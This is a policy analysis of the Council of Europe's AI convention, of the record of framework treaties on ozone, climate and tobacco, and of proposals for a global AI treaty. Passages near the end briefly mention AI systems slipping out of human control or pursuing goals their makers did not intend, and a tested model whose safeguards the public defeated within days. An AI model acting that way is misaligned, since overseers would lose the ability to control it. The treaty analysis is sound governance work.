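- **National defence.** The convention does not cover it at all, because the Council of Europe's own statute leaves defence outside the organisation's work.
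- **Research and development.** The convention does not cover systems that nobody has yet made available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The convention sets no duties specific to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include them, but Article 16 ties risk management to a system's "context and intended use", and a general-purpose model may have thousands of uses. A government could assess individual applications without ever examining the model they run on. A model that could help someone build a weapon would threaten the right to life, but no article specifically requires its developer to test for that ability.

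### What changed after the first draft

In June 2022, the chair of the negotiating committee proposed a first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2022). It was considerably stricter than the treaty that governments adopted in May 2024.

| Subject | Draft of June 2022 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Same coverage as public bodies | Each party chooses how to address the risks |
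| National security | Covered, though laws could restrict some individual rights | Parties may leave it out |
| Research | Covered | Mostly excluded until the system is available for use |
| Banned uses | Harmful social scoring, and public authorities' use of biometrics to identify people or infer emotions | None; parties assess whether they need bans |
| Human review | A right to it when AI substantially informs a decision affecting someone's rights | No explicit right |
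| Method for assessing risk | Based on a model in an appendix to the treaty | Each party chooses its own |
| Regular reports by parties | Not required | First report due within two years of joining |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates what governments gave up, because they had never agreed to the chair's draft. Some of the draft's provisions also needed work. For example, its ban on biometric identification, read literally, would have applied to automatic passport gates. The reporting duty is an improvement on the draft.

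In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study from the think tank Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), Hoxtell (2025) attributes the two largest concessions to opposite sides. His account relies heavily on interviews.

The United States insisted it could accept binding rules only for public authorities and their contractors. Congress had not decided how to regulate AI companies, and the Biden administration did not want a treaty to settle the question first. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the US position. The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted companies covered by default, with a right for states to opt out. It had to settle for a requirement that each party declare whether it would apply the convention's rules to companies or address their conduct in other ways.

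The United States wanted the convention to cover national security, but the EU refused. American officials argued that security obligations would keep out states that abuse human rights, such as China, unless they accepted those obligations. But EU member states had insisted on removing national security from the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the convention.

Governments more generally resisted detailed rules on research because they feared such rules would stifle innovation. Civil society groups opposed all these limits but could not take part in the drafting group, where governments settled the text. In an open letter to the American secretary of state, they argued that the United States could exempt itself from provisions that conflicted with its law without asking every other country to give up safeguards.

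The final text partly meets that objection, since any party can still apply every obligation to companies. The concession mainly made it politically easier for a government not to do so. It can now promise "other appropriate measures", whereas the Commission's proposal would have required it to openly exempt its companies from a human rights treaty.

The concession on national security is harder for individual parties to undo. In the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2024), a committee of parliamentarians proposed letting states restrict the convention only where this was "necessary" to protect security or defence. A court could then have asked whether a restriction was necessary. Governments kept the wider exclusion, which covers any activity related to national security.

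### One ratification in two years

The convention enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three by members of the Council of Europe. The 2022 draft would have required six, including four by members.

The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) had started the process the previous June. The European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as dnoticias.pt's *Parlamento Europeu aprova assinatura de acordo sobre inteligência artificial* reported. Ratification required little further change, because EU officials had negotiated on the basis that complying with the AI Act would satisfy the convention.

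The EU's ratification counts towards the required five, but the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, and if they leave the convention to the EU, those three must come from the Council's other 19 members. Fifteen of the 19 have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other signatories are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay.

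Getting three ratifications from fifteen willing states should not be hard, and Hoxtell thought the treaty would probably enter into force. But ratification has been slow for such an accommodating text. The tobacco convention received 40 ratifications in less time, although it was open to many more countries.

The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified. Hoxtell judged in November 2025 that it was "highly unlikely" to do so under President Trump. The other three governments that pressed for flexibility on companies have also signed but not ratified, so the concession has not yet secured a binding commitment from any of the four. Negotiators at Kyoto also made concessions to secure US participation, but the United States never joined the protocol.

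China, India and Russia did not take part in the negotiations. After the convention enters into force, other countries can be invited to join if every existing party agrees. The convention is therefore an unlikely forum for rules binding both the United States and China, and some researchers have proposed a separate worldwide convention.

### How the rules could tighten

The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and the parliamentarians' report describes them as necessary because the convention is so general. In November 2025, however, Hoxtell still treated protocols as something the convention's COP might adopt one day. The follow-up work so far is advisory. In November 2024 the negotiating committee published HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's web page *Responsible Artificial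 Intelligence* also lists a September 2026 recommendation on AI in education.

Amending the convention would be harder than amending the ozone or climate treaties. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member governments, must approve an amendment, and every party must then accept it, so a single party could block it. The drafters intended this procedure for minor changes and expected governments to make major ones through protocols.

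The 2022 draft had a quicker way to revise its appendix, which was to contain the model for assessing risk. The parties could have changed it by unanimous decision, and the change would have taken effect 30 days after official notice, without ratification. The appendix was still blank, and unanimity is hard to reach, but the parties could have used this procedure to add tests for new kinds of AI. HUDERIA can be changed just as easily, but no government has to use it.

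The COP will be able to recommend interpretations of the convention. These will not bind the parties, but the parties should take them into account in good faith. The tobacco convention's guidelines had a similar status and still helped Uruguay and Australia defend their laws. The AI convention's COP could, for example, recommend that parties assess general-purpose models before release. But unlike the ozone and climate COPs, it has no fixed schedule and meets only when a majority of parties or the Committee of Ministers requests a meeting. Like the climate COP, it must also adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, though a small group of like-minded parties may find agreement easier.

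Parties can also tighten their obligations by changing their declarations on private companies. The drafters expected governments that chose other measures to go further as they developed their regulation, and the parliamentarians hoped that reporting and peer pressure would encourage this. The evidence from the Paris Agreement on such pressure is not very promising. The explanatory report also describes no rule against loosening obligations, and parties may amend their declarations "at any time".

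### Is it better to start with principles?

Hoxtell concludes that the convention's flexibility should help it last but will probably limit its effect. He expects governments to apply it unevenly and sees its treatment of companies and national security as its main weaknesses. He overstates the weakness on companies when he describes private activity as largely exempt, since every party must address the risks companies create. His broader conclusion is still sound, because a party can meet that obligation by doing very little.

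The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, made a similar criticism before the talks ended. It warned that such general and "largely declarative" provisions would lead countries to apply the convention differently, and objected that the draft set no red lines.

Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, defends the approach by arguing that rules on AI had to be "binding yet flexible", with shared values that each state could fit into its own legal system. Supporters add that principles will outlast rules written for particular technologies, and point to the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which countries around the world still use.

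The cybercrime convention is a weaker precedent than it looks. It avoids naming particular technologies but is still precise about conduct, because it requires parties to criminalize specific acts, such as breaking into a computer system. It is also not hard for a vague treaty to last, as the wetlands convention has for more than fifty years.

Supporters have a better argument about the courts. Hoxtell reports that national judges could use the convention's principles when they apply existing rights to AI, and that the European Court of Human Rights might draw on them indirectly. That court already has authority over all 46 members of the Council of Europe, and the treaty it enforces has no general exclusion for national security. Its judgments could make the convention's vague principles more specific without an amendment or a protocol. But this would do little to bind the United States,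 Canada or Japan, which are outside the court's jurisdiction.

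## Whether weak conventions deepen: evidence across treaties

Supporters of the AI convention hope that courts and later agreements will make its vague principles more demanding. Supporters of other framework conventions have had similar hopes, and several of those treaties are now old enough to compare. Some became much stricter, but there is little evidence that a weak first text was the reason. There is better evidence that it helped to have cheap substitutes, quick procedures for changing the rules, and disadvantages for countries that stayed out.

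### The cases side by side

The fourth column shows the number of months from each convention's adoption to the adoption of its first protocol with specific duties. The figure in brackets is the number of months from the convention's adoption to that protocol's entry into force.

| Convention | First duties | What governments added | Months | Main route | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
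| Acid rain, 1979 | Monitor pollution and "endeavour" to limit it | Eight protocols, seven of which control emissions | 68 (94) | New protocols, each ratified separately | Estimates for sulphur range from nothing to about a fifth less |
| Ozone, 1985 | Research and "appropriate measures" | Phase-outs of CFCs and other chemicals | 30 (45) | Adjustments that bind every party | Use of the chemicals has nearly ended; the treaty's share is debated |
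| Climate, 1992 | Reporting and a voluntary aim | Kyoto targets, now expired; Paris pledges | 67 (153) | Negotiated targets, then self-chosen pledges | About 7 per cent lower emissions in countries with Kyoto targets; no proven global cut |
| Tobacco, 2003 | Named laws, some with deadlines | Guidelines; one protocol, on smuggling | 114 (184) | Non-binding guidelines | The recommended laws work; the treaty's own effect is unproven |
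| Wetlands, 1971 | List one site and promote conservation | Guidance, but hardly any binding duties | None | Resolutions | Listed sites do better, perhaps because governments listed healthy ones |
| Toxic chemicals, 2001 | Control twelve chemicals | 25 more entries | No protocol needed; first additions after 96 | Listings that bind unless a party opts out | Levels mostly low or falling, but many bans came first |

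How long a convention takes to produce its first protocol is a poor guide to what happens afterwards. The acid rain and climate conventions took almost equally long, but the acid rain convention went on to six more protocols with emission controls, while the climate convention's targets lapsed. Ratifying a protocol could also take longer than negotiating it, as it did for Kyoto.

The ozone treaties have the clearest outcome. *Lessons for COP30*, an article on the environmental news site Earth.Org, puts the worldwide phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 98 per cent. In the other rows, we can infer little about the effect from the number of added rules, because a new rule does not necessarily deepen a treaty.

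### How taking part might change governments

Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes a school of thought he calls transformationalist. Its members believe that governments come to want stricter rules because taking part in a treaty exposes them to new information and arguments. The idea has several versions, and each predicts something researchers could observe.

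If shared science reduces doubt, governments' views of the harm should converge after joint research, and members of the treaty should change their policies sooner than non-members. The best evidence comes from acid rain, where delegates who had thought sulphur was a local problem later negotiated using jointly produced maps and models of how it spreads. Downs objects that relevant findings also reach non-members through the press and campaign groups, and he knew of no evidence that ignorance kept non-members from acting. His objection fits the ozone hole, which British scientists reported without help from the Vienna Convention. It fits critical loads less well, because newspapers can report that lakes are dying but cannot supply figures that thirty governments accept as a basis for dividing up the work.

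If reporting builds capacity, as it is supposed to, countries with weak administrations should produce better data and then better policies, with larger gains where the treaty provides money and advice. The most useful evidence concerns review rather than reporting alone. Victor cites research on the North Sea, where ministers set ambitious non-binding goals at regular conferences and reviewed what each country had done. Governments had to explain in these reviews why they had fallen short, and the process helped turn the goals into plans that they followed. Bodansky and Diringer note that the ministers' declarations later became the basis for binding rules. The states around the North Sea already had capable administrations, though, so the case is better evidence that review keeps governments accountable than that it builds capacity.

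Downs also doubts that weak capacity is always an accident. Governments choose how many inspectors to hire, and officials choose how hard to work. If the usual response to a breach is an offer of money, some governments may decide that complying is not urgent.

Trust should show up differently, with governments giving an institution powers they once refused it, after watching it work. World trade is a good example. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began in the 1940s without a system for settling disputes. Panels began hearing cases in the 1950s, but a losing government could block the result. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), agreed in 1994, a ruling stands unless every member rejects it. Bodansky and Diringer see this history as a slow growth of authority.

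Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, explain the same history as a response to the fear of cheating. They argue that governments were about to lower trade barriers much further and would not have done so without a more reliable way to punish violations. American pressure also played a part. Between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to the GATT. Both explanations could be right, but the trade case is not enough to tell them apart. Experience also does not always increase trust. In 1966 members of the European Community limited the majority voting that their founding treaty provided for.

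A weak first step can also serve as a trial. Bodansky and Diringer give the example of two voluntary codes that governments adopted in the late 1980s, under which a country exporting hazardous chemicals should first obtain the importing country's consent. Governments made this procedure binding in the Rotterdam Convention of 1998. The example supports starting with a weak measure, but it is not evidence for starting with a framework convention, because the first step was a pair of voluntary codes.

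The last version of the idea is that campaigners and judges can cite a norm once it is written into a treaty. If so, countries with independent courts and active campaign groups should change more. *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* calls the tobacco convention "of paramount importance" in Uruguay's defence against Philip Morris. That somewhat overstates its role, but the convention did help to protect a government that had already acted. Evidence that a norm made a reluctant government act is harder to find.

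*Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* looked for that kind of effect and found little. WHO's members adopted the voluntary code in 2010 to discourage rich countries from recruiting health workers that poor countries need. Four years later, most of the informed people interviewed in four high-income countries reported no significant change in policy as a direct result of the code, much as in interviews eleven months after its adoption. A binding treaty might have done better, and interviews can miss gradual influence. But the paper's explanation is that effective agreements need incentives for the governments concerned, some way to promote compliance, and well-resourced groups that push for action, and this would apply to many conventions too.

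### The difficulty of keeping a deep treaty

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that good compliance with treaties does not show that cooperation has succeeded. Governments choose their treaties and seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance with weakly enforced treaties may only mean that governments avoided the difficult ones. The three writers compare this to a school orchestra that makes no more mistakes after its rehearsals are cut by three-quarters, because it has switched to easier music. The school board might wrongly conclude that rehearsals are useless.

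The definition of depth used for the other treaties comes from Downs and colleagues. Their main theoretical claim is that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. In simplified form, a state will keep its promise if

*g* ≤ *b* × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

Here *g* is what the state would gain by cheating once, *b* is what the treaty is worth to it each year, δ is how much it values next year compared with this one, and *T* is how many years the other parties would suspend the treaty in response.

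Take a state that values each year 5 per cent less than the one before, so that δ is 0.95:

- In a shallow treaty worth $3 million a year, cheating saves $2 million. Suspending the deal for one year costs the cheat $2.85 million, which is enough to deter it.
- In a deeper treaty worth $5 million a year, cheating saves $20 million. Four years' suspension costs the cheat only $17.6 million, so the others must threaten five.
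- Even permanent suspension of the deeper treaty costs only $95 million. If cheating saved more than that, the others would need a different penalty.

In the tariff model that Downs and colleagues use, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 per cent. Two periods of punishment can sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even endless punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

The model applies only where each state would gain by cheating while the others comply. Many treaties don't give states that incentive. For example, if states agree on a common procedure for emergencies at sea, none gains by using a different one, so they don't need to threaten each other. States usually can gain by cheating on pollution treaties, but suspending the deal is a clumsy threat when it means polluting more. Governments then need some other penalty, such as a loss of trade.

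The history of oil pollution from ships fits the theory well. From 1954 to 1978, treaty rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to install separate tanks for ballast water. Almost all tankers complied, even though the equipment was expensive and took up cargo space. Port officials could detain a ship without the right certificate, and detention cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

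The new rule was also far easier to check, since an inspector can see a tank in port but not a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues accept that this mattered, but argue that detecting violations would have achieved little without the threat of detaining ships. We can't tell from this case how much each contributed. But the regime did become much more effective after its members, with more than two decades of experience with the old rule, changed both the type of rule and the penalty.

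Other cases fit the theory less well. The first START treaty cut American and Soviet nuclear delivery vehicles by about 30 per cent without any enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the cuts may not have been as deep as they looked. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any deep treaty without enforcement will have some political change behind it.

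Downs and colleagues also cite economists who thought the Montreal Protocol mostly wrote down cuts that producers were ready to make. This fits the 1987 limits better than the later phase-outs, and the protocol did penalize non-parties by restricting trade with them. They concede that technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They argue for enforcement partly because governments know how to write a penalty into a treaty but don't know how to invent a cheap substitute on demand.

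### Keen members first

A framework convention is meant to bring in nearly every country first and strengthen the rules later. Governments could instead start with a small group that wants strict rules and admit others later, as France and Germany did with the European Coal and Steel Community in the 1950s. Downs asks how long integration would have taken if they had first designed an agreement weak enough for Britain to join.

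Downs reports a test of the two approaches from an unpublished paper he wrote with colleagues. They examined fifty environmental agreements in force that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named a specific sanction or procedure. They scored each agreement for enforcement and for depth, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two scores, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

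They then looked for agreements that followed the transformationalist model, with near-universal membership, soft initial commitments, near-unanimous decision-making and no coercive enforcement. Fourteen had all four features. Seven others had started with fewer members and much stronger enforcement.

- The median agreement in the smaller, stricter group was 53 per cent deeper. The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for the number of members.
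- Nearly a third of the inclusive agreements appeared to have achieved nothing.
- The stricter agreements increased their membership by an average of 308 per cent, which would take a treaty from ten members to about 41.

These results count against the view that strict rules permanently deter new members, but they are much weaker evidence about depth. The researchers estimated depth by comparing members' behaviour at signing with later accounts of the agreement's impact. Because the baseline is fixed at signing, this method can credit a treaty with changes that would have happened anyway. For example, the collapse of Soviet industry could make the first sulphur protocol look deep. States that start a strict treaty are also likely to be those that already planned to act. The membership figure favours treaties that start small, since one that starts with 150 members cannot quadruple.

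Downs argues that starting with a small group of states works only if the first members gain a good deal even when the difficult states stay out. A ban on land mines meets this condition because many of the countries that suffer from mines were willing to sign. Kyoto arguably did not, because outsiders could gain business when members limited their emissions, whereas the Montreal Protocol had made staying out expensive.

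The acid rain convention combined the two approaches. Nearly all of Europe joined the weak convention, a keen group adopted the 30 per cent sulphur cut, and the United Kingdom and others later signed a protocol with a different design. A framework convention can therefore include a strict agreement among a smaller group of members. This becomes difficult when adopting a protocol requires every member's consent, as it does in the climate regime.

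### Institutions designed to be empty

Downs and his colleagues think that governments settle for shallow treaties because they cannot trust or punish one another. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov argues that in some cases governments deliberately create "empty institutions", which have no power to make or carry out policy. These institutions hide the failure of negotiations and let governments appear to be acting. They can also take the place of institutions that would have done more.

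The United Nations Forum on Forests is one of his examples. Governments failed to agree on a forest treaty in the 1990s and created the forum in 2000. It still meets, and it can discuss forests and adopt recommendations but cannot impose binding rules.

It is hard to prove that governments intended an institution to be empty, because a failed compromise can produce the same text. The best evidence is the institution's mandate and who asked for it. The Vienna Convention was weak but had a way to become stronger, because it came with a resolution calling for further talks on a protocol. A treaty whose scope excludes the main cause of a problem, as opponents of limits on plastic production have sought, would be closer to Dimitrov's description of an empty institution. So would a standing conference that can discuss any subject but needs the consent of states opposed to a decision before it can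 make one.

An institution can also become empty, or cease to be empty, without anyone planning it. The wetlands convention had no amendment procedure when governments adopted it, which seems more like an oversight than a deliberate choice. For a government deciding whether to accept a weak text, the drafters' intentions matter less than whether the text lets likely opponents of stronger rules veto them.

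### What the larger studies found

Studies of a few famous treaties can mislead, so researchers have also compared large numbers of treaties. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the belief that strong treaties attract fewer members. They recorded the features of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols and counted how many states had ratified each by 2006, allowing for how long it had been open.

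| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical obligations | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6%, not significant |
| Enforcement | +6%, not significant |
| Dispute settlement | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |

Numerical targets deterred some states from ratifying, but monitoring and enforcement apparently did not. A treaty could more than make up for the lost ratifications by offering assistance to developing countries, because the effects multiply. A treaty that would otherwise have attracted 20 ratifications would get 14 with numerical targets, and about 105 with both targets and assistance. If that is right, negotiators have less reason to begin with a vague text than supporters of framework conventions assume.

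The study's figures for the climate treaties support the same conclusion. Its model predicts 118 ratifications for the climate convention, which had been open for 14 years, and 64 for Kyoto, which had been open for eight. That is 8.4 and 8.0 a year, so in the model, little of the gap comes from differences in the treaties' design, such as Kyoto's targets.

The huge figure for assistance may partly reflect negotiators' tendency to include it in treaties they already expect the whole world to join. Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a feature was present, and they admit that most of the enforcement provisions may have been weak, in which case states had no reason to fear them. The study also counts ratifications rather than changes in behaviour. Most states that ratified Kyoto had no target, so their membership is weak evidence of whether countries accept demanding duties for themselves.

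*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest study of treaties' effects. Steven Hoffman, who had earlier called for a treaty on antimicrobial resistance, spent ten years on it. He explained in an article for Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy, that his team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. They statistically combined the results of the 82 better studies.

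Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement showed potential to make treaties in these other fields more effective. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman therefore advise policymakers to use enforcement mechanisms.

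The synthesis also gives some support to the idea that norms matter. Where treaties had effects, they seemed to work by changing what governments regarded as normal rather than through longer-term legal processes. This suggests that Downs and his colleagues underrate persuasion, but it does not support the expectation that a weak convention will slowly gain strength through the law.

The evidence is too limited to conclude that treaties in general have "mostly failed." The synthesis draws on 224 evaluations, which would cover fewer than one in a thousand of the 250,000 treaties in existence even if each evaluated a different treaty. *Lessons for COP30* mistakenly describes the synthesis as an analysis of all 250,000. Researchers also prefer to study famous treaties with good data, and nobody knows whether obscure ones do better or worse.

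The underlying studies share some deeper problems:

- Governments choose which treaties to join. Keen governments may join first, which makes a treaty look better than it is. But governments also write treaties for problems that are getting worse, which makes it look worse.
- The comparison disappears when nearly everyone joins, so the Montreal Protocol, the clearest success, is among the hardest treaties to evaluate in this way.
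- Deepening takes decades. A study of the ozone regime that stopped in 1988 would have found almost nothing, and one of the climate regime that stopped in 1998 might have been far too hopeful.
- Enforcement is not assigned at random either. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. Trade also differs from most other fields because an injured state can raise its own tariffs in response.

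Enforcement is therefore fairly consistently associated with treaties that work, and a plausible theory and a few good cases support the link. This does not prove that adding a penalty to a weak treaty would make it work.

### Conditions that go with deepening

The best-supported condition for deepening is that compliance becomes cheaper. Substitutes helped with CFCs and with many of the toxic chemicals added to the Stockholm lists. In a less known example from Downs, North Sea governments banned oil-based fluids for drilling new wells after companies had developed water-based ones. Even the strongest advocates of enforcement accept that prices matter more. Governments only partly control the cost of compliance, but they can subsidise research and, as with CFCs, set a limit that gives firms a reason to invent substitutes.

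*The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a 2022 research review, describes a related condition. It calls a problem benign when states want the same outcome and increasingly malign as their interests diverge. Pollution of a shared river is often malign because the upstream country pays for cuts that benefit its downstream neighbour. A treaty may look powerful because its problem was benign or became so. This is a good explanation of much of the difference between ozone and climate, though it is easy to apply in hindsight. In 1985, European governments and CFC producers did not regard ozone as an easy case.

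Conventions also tend to deepen more when they have a quick procedure for tightening their rules. The clearest comparison is the pesticide chlorpyrifos, which governments listed under the treaty that allows a vote but not under the one that requires consensus, although the two treaties also impose different duties. The slow growth of the wetlands rules and the fast adjustments under the Montreal Protocol fit the same pattern. But a good procedure isn't enough by itself, because parties can decline to use it.

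There is fair evidence that treaties work better when joining brings benefits or staying out brings penalties. It comes from the ozone trade restrictions, the detention of tankers, and the association between enforcement and effect across many treaties. Money for poorer countries seems to persuade them to join, but there is less evidence that it makes them do more. Shared measurement probably helped the acid rain talks, but the evidence that it helps elsewhere is thin.

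No one can rank these conditions with confidence, because few conventions have been studied well and the conditions tend to occur together, as nearly all of them did in the ozone regime. A weak first text has the least support as a cause of later strength. It may bring in some states that numerical targets would deter, but the wetlands convention had the same advantage and hardly deepened in fifty years.

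## Proposals for a global framework convention on AI

Two groups of researchers have proposed a worldwide framework convention, separate from the Council of Europe's, that would cover the most powerful AI models. Others think a framework convention is too slow for AI and want governments to begin by limiting the largest models. So far, governments have agreed only to hold talks, set up a scientific panel and open a channel for warning of incidents.

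### A convention with nine possible protocols

The most detailed plan is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The plan gives the convention three aims and suggests protocols for each.

| Aim | Possible protocols |
|---|---|
| Realise and share the benefits of AI | Access to AI tools and skills; AI for global public goods, such as vaccines; sharing the income from AI |
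| Reduce global risks | Public safety; concentration of power; manipulation of beliefs; military use |
| Make legitimate decisions | Decisions about future AI that affect everyone; worldwide reflection on human-level and possibly sentient AI |

The convention would contain little more than an objective, some principles and a Conference of the Parties (COP). Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest leaving most other institutions to the protocols so that governments can sign quickly. But they want a protocol on public safety at once, covering the use of AI as a weapon, for example to design a new pathogen, and loss of human control over AI systems. They put it first because the harm could be catastrophic and might come within a few years, and because every state has an interest in avoiding it.

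The protocol would sort AI systems by the risk they pose to the world:

- **Negligible risk:** no common rules.
- **Manageable risk:** developers and users need a national licence that meets global standards, which could include outside safety tests and protection against theft of the model.
- **Tolerable risk:** only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system, so that companies and countries don't cut corners in a race.
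- **Unacceptable risk:** nobody may build the system until adequate controls exist.

A political council would set the thresholds, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would write standards and check compliance, and another body would settle disputes. The joint laboratory would be the fifth institution.

The tiers let the rules change with the technology. If progress is slow and safety research goes well, national licences would cover nearly all systems. If AI advances quickly and nobody knows how to control it, development of many systems would move to the laboratory, and even the laboratory would not build the most powerful ones.

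Governments would decide how much risk to accept, and scientists would estimate how risky each system is. Cass-Beggs and colleagues compare this with nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor core to be below one in 10,000 a year. They concede that methods for estimating AI risk are at an early stage, and want regulators to use the most cautious reasonable estimate when experts disagree. That choice could matter more than the tiers themselves, because most new models might go to the joint laboratory under a cautious estimate but stay with private companies under a middling one.

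They also admit that governments lack tools to detect how others use computing power, and that nobody has worked out how to persuade states to accept such limits. The framework doesn't solve this problem, because a government that disliked the joint laboratory could join the convention and stay out of the protocol, as three-fifths of the tobacco convention's parties have done with the smuggling protocol.

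### Putting duties in the first text

Villalobos and Maas try to reduce that risk with a hybrid convention that is specific where governments already agree. It would prohibit certain kinds of advanced AI, such as systems that can plan further ahead, that might pursue goals their makers did not intend, or that people could easily misuse on a wide scale. An international institution would start verifying compliance immediately. If governments would not accept a full verification system, the convention would set up a basic one that the COP could develop without a protocol.

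The convention would also list protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. Its members could make access to their markets, or to some of the benefits of AI, depend on following the rules.

A single broad treaty might also keep AI governance from splitting into two regimes. Villalobos and Maas worry that the United States and its allies could write one set of rules centred on model safety, while China and excluded developing countries write another centred on sharing benefits. A treaty with general duties on both subjects could keep the two groups together.

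The proposal's weak point is its claim that governments already agree on prohibitions. As evidence, Villalobos and Maas cite General Assembly resolutions supporting "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and a growing view among governments and experts that some uses should be banned. But the members of the Council of Europe and their partners, a far more like-minded group, could not agree to ban any use. The proposed prohibitions also need narrower wording. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so a literal ban on longer-range planning would cover ordinary products.

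A duty to negotiate protocols by a set date would have limited effect, because a government could attend every session and still reject every draft. The Pandemic Agreement's negotiators have already missed one deadline for its annex. Still, listing protocols in the convention would make it harder for opponents to argue later that a subject is outside its scope, an argument they might make under the draft plastics treaty.

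### Limits first, exit later

Most rivals to these proposals start by setting a threshold for training computation. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed recent proposals and found that most would regulate any model above such a threshold. Training computation generally rises with a model's abilities, and it is easier to monitor than most other features of AI because it depends on chips from a concentrated supply chain.

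Scholefield and colleagues recommend a "conditional" treaty that would let developers freely train models below a threshold. To train models above it, developers would have to pass audits of the model, their information security and their risk management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

In the review, the thresholds researchers propose range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, so the strictest is 10,000 times lower than the loosest. The European Union's AI Act applies its rules for models with "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations.

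An audit also cannot prove that a model is safe. Small changes to the wording of a test can alter the result, and testers cannot foresee every dangerous ability. The review cites the British safety institute's own view that such tests cannot certify safety. Decisions to pause development would therefore depend on judgement, and governments would sometimes suspect one another of using pauses to hold back a competitor.

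*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) addresses what happens after NATO's members and China, by assumption, agree to cap the computation used to train a model. Better data and algorithms would still allow some progress under the cap. The parties would create an organisation to propose conditions for raising the cap, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The agreement would last five years. If the parties had not settled on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

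Finke wants to set limits on AI first and settle the conditions for relaxing them later, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned. This reverses the order of the Vienna Convention on ozone, which began with research.

The conditions would be hard to write. One option is to require that a model resist attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours in total without defeating it on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the test to the public, several people defeated it on all ten within five days.

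Another option is to wait for a period with few harmful incidents, but the parties would first have to agree on what to count. Finke cites a database with 370 incidents in 2025. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) uses a different database and reports more than 7,900 for 2024. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause incidents deliberately.

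Finke's proposed agreement would let a party leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose that period because a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to catch up, and the fastest-built leading data centre so far took about four months. He says he would omit the clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Similar clauses in earlier arms treaties have a mixed record. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other members still dispute whether that withdrawal was valid.

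### How far AI could move between two treaties

One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Several more recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. The table applies both rates to the interval between each of three earlier conventions and its first protocol with specific duties.

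| Convention | Months to first protocol | Doublings at one every four months | Doublings at one every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 30 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Climate | 67 | 16.8 | 9.6 |
| Tobacco | 114 | 28.5 | 16.3 |

This calculation is not a forecast. Starting from tasks that take a person two working days, 7.5 doublings would reach tasks that take about 17 months. The 28.5 doublings in the tobacco row would reach tasks that take about three million years, so the trend must break down at some point.

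The measure has other limits. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models reached that level in 2026, so it is hard to tell whether the trend is continuing. A model that fails half the time may be of little use for important work, and a doubling of task length does not mean the danger has doubled. Some forecasters also expect much slower progress. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AI to outperform top professionals in nearly all non-physical work by 2050, assuming it happens this century.

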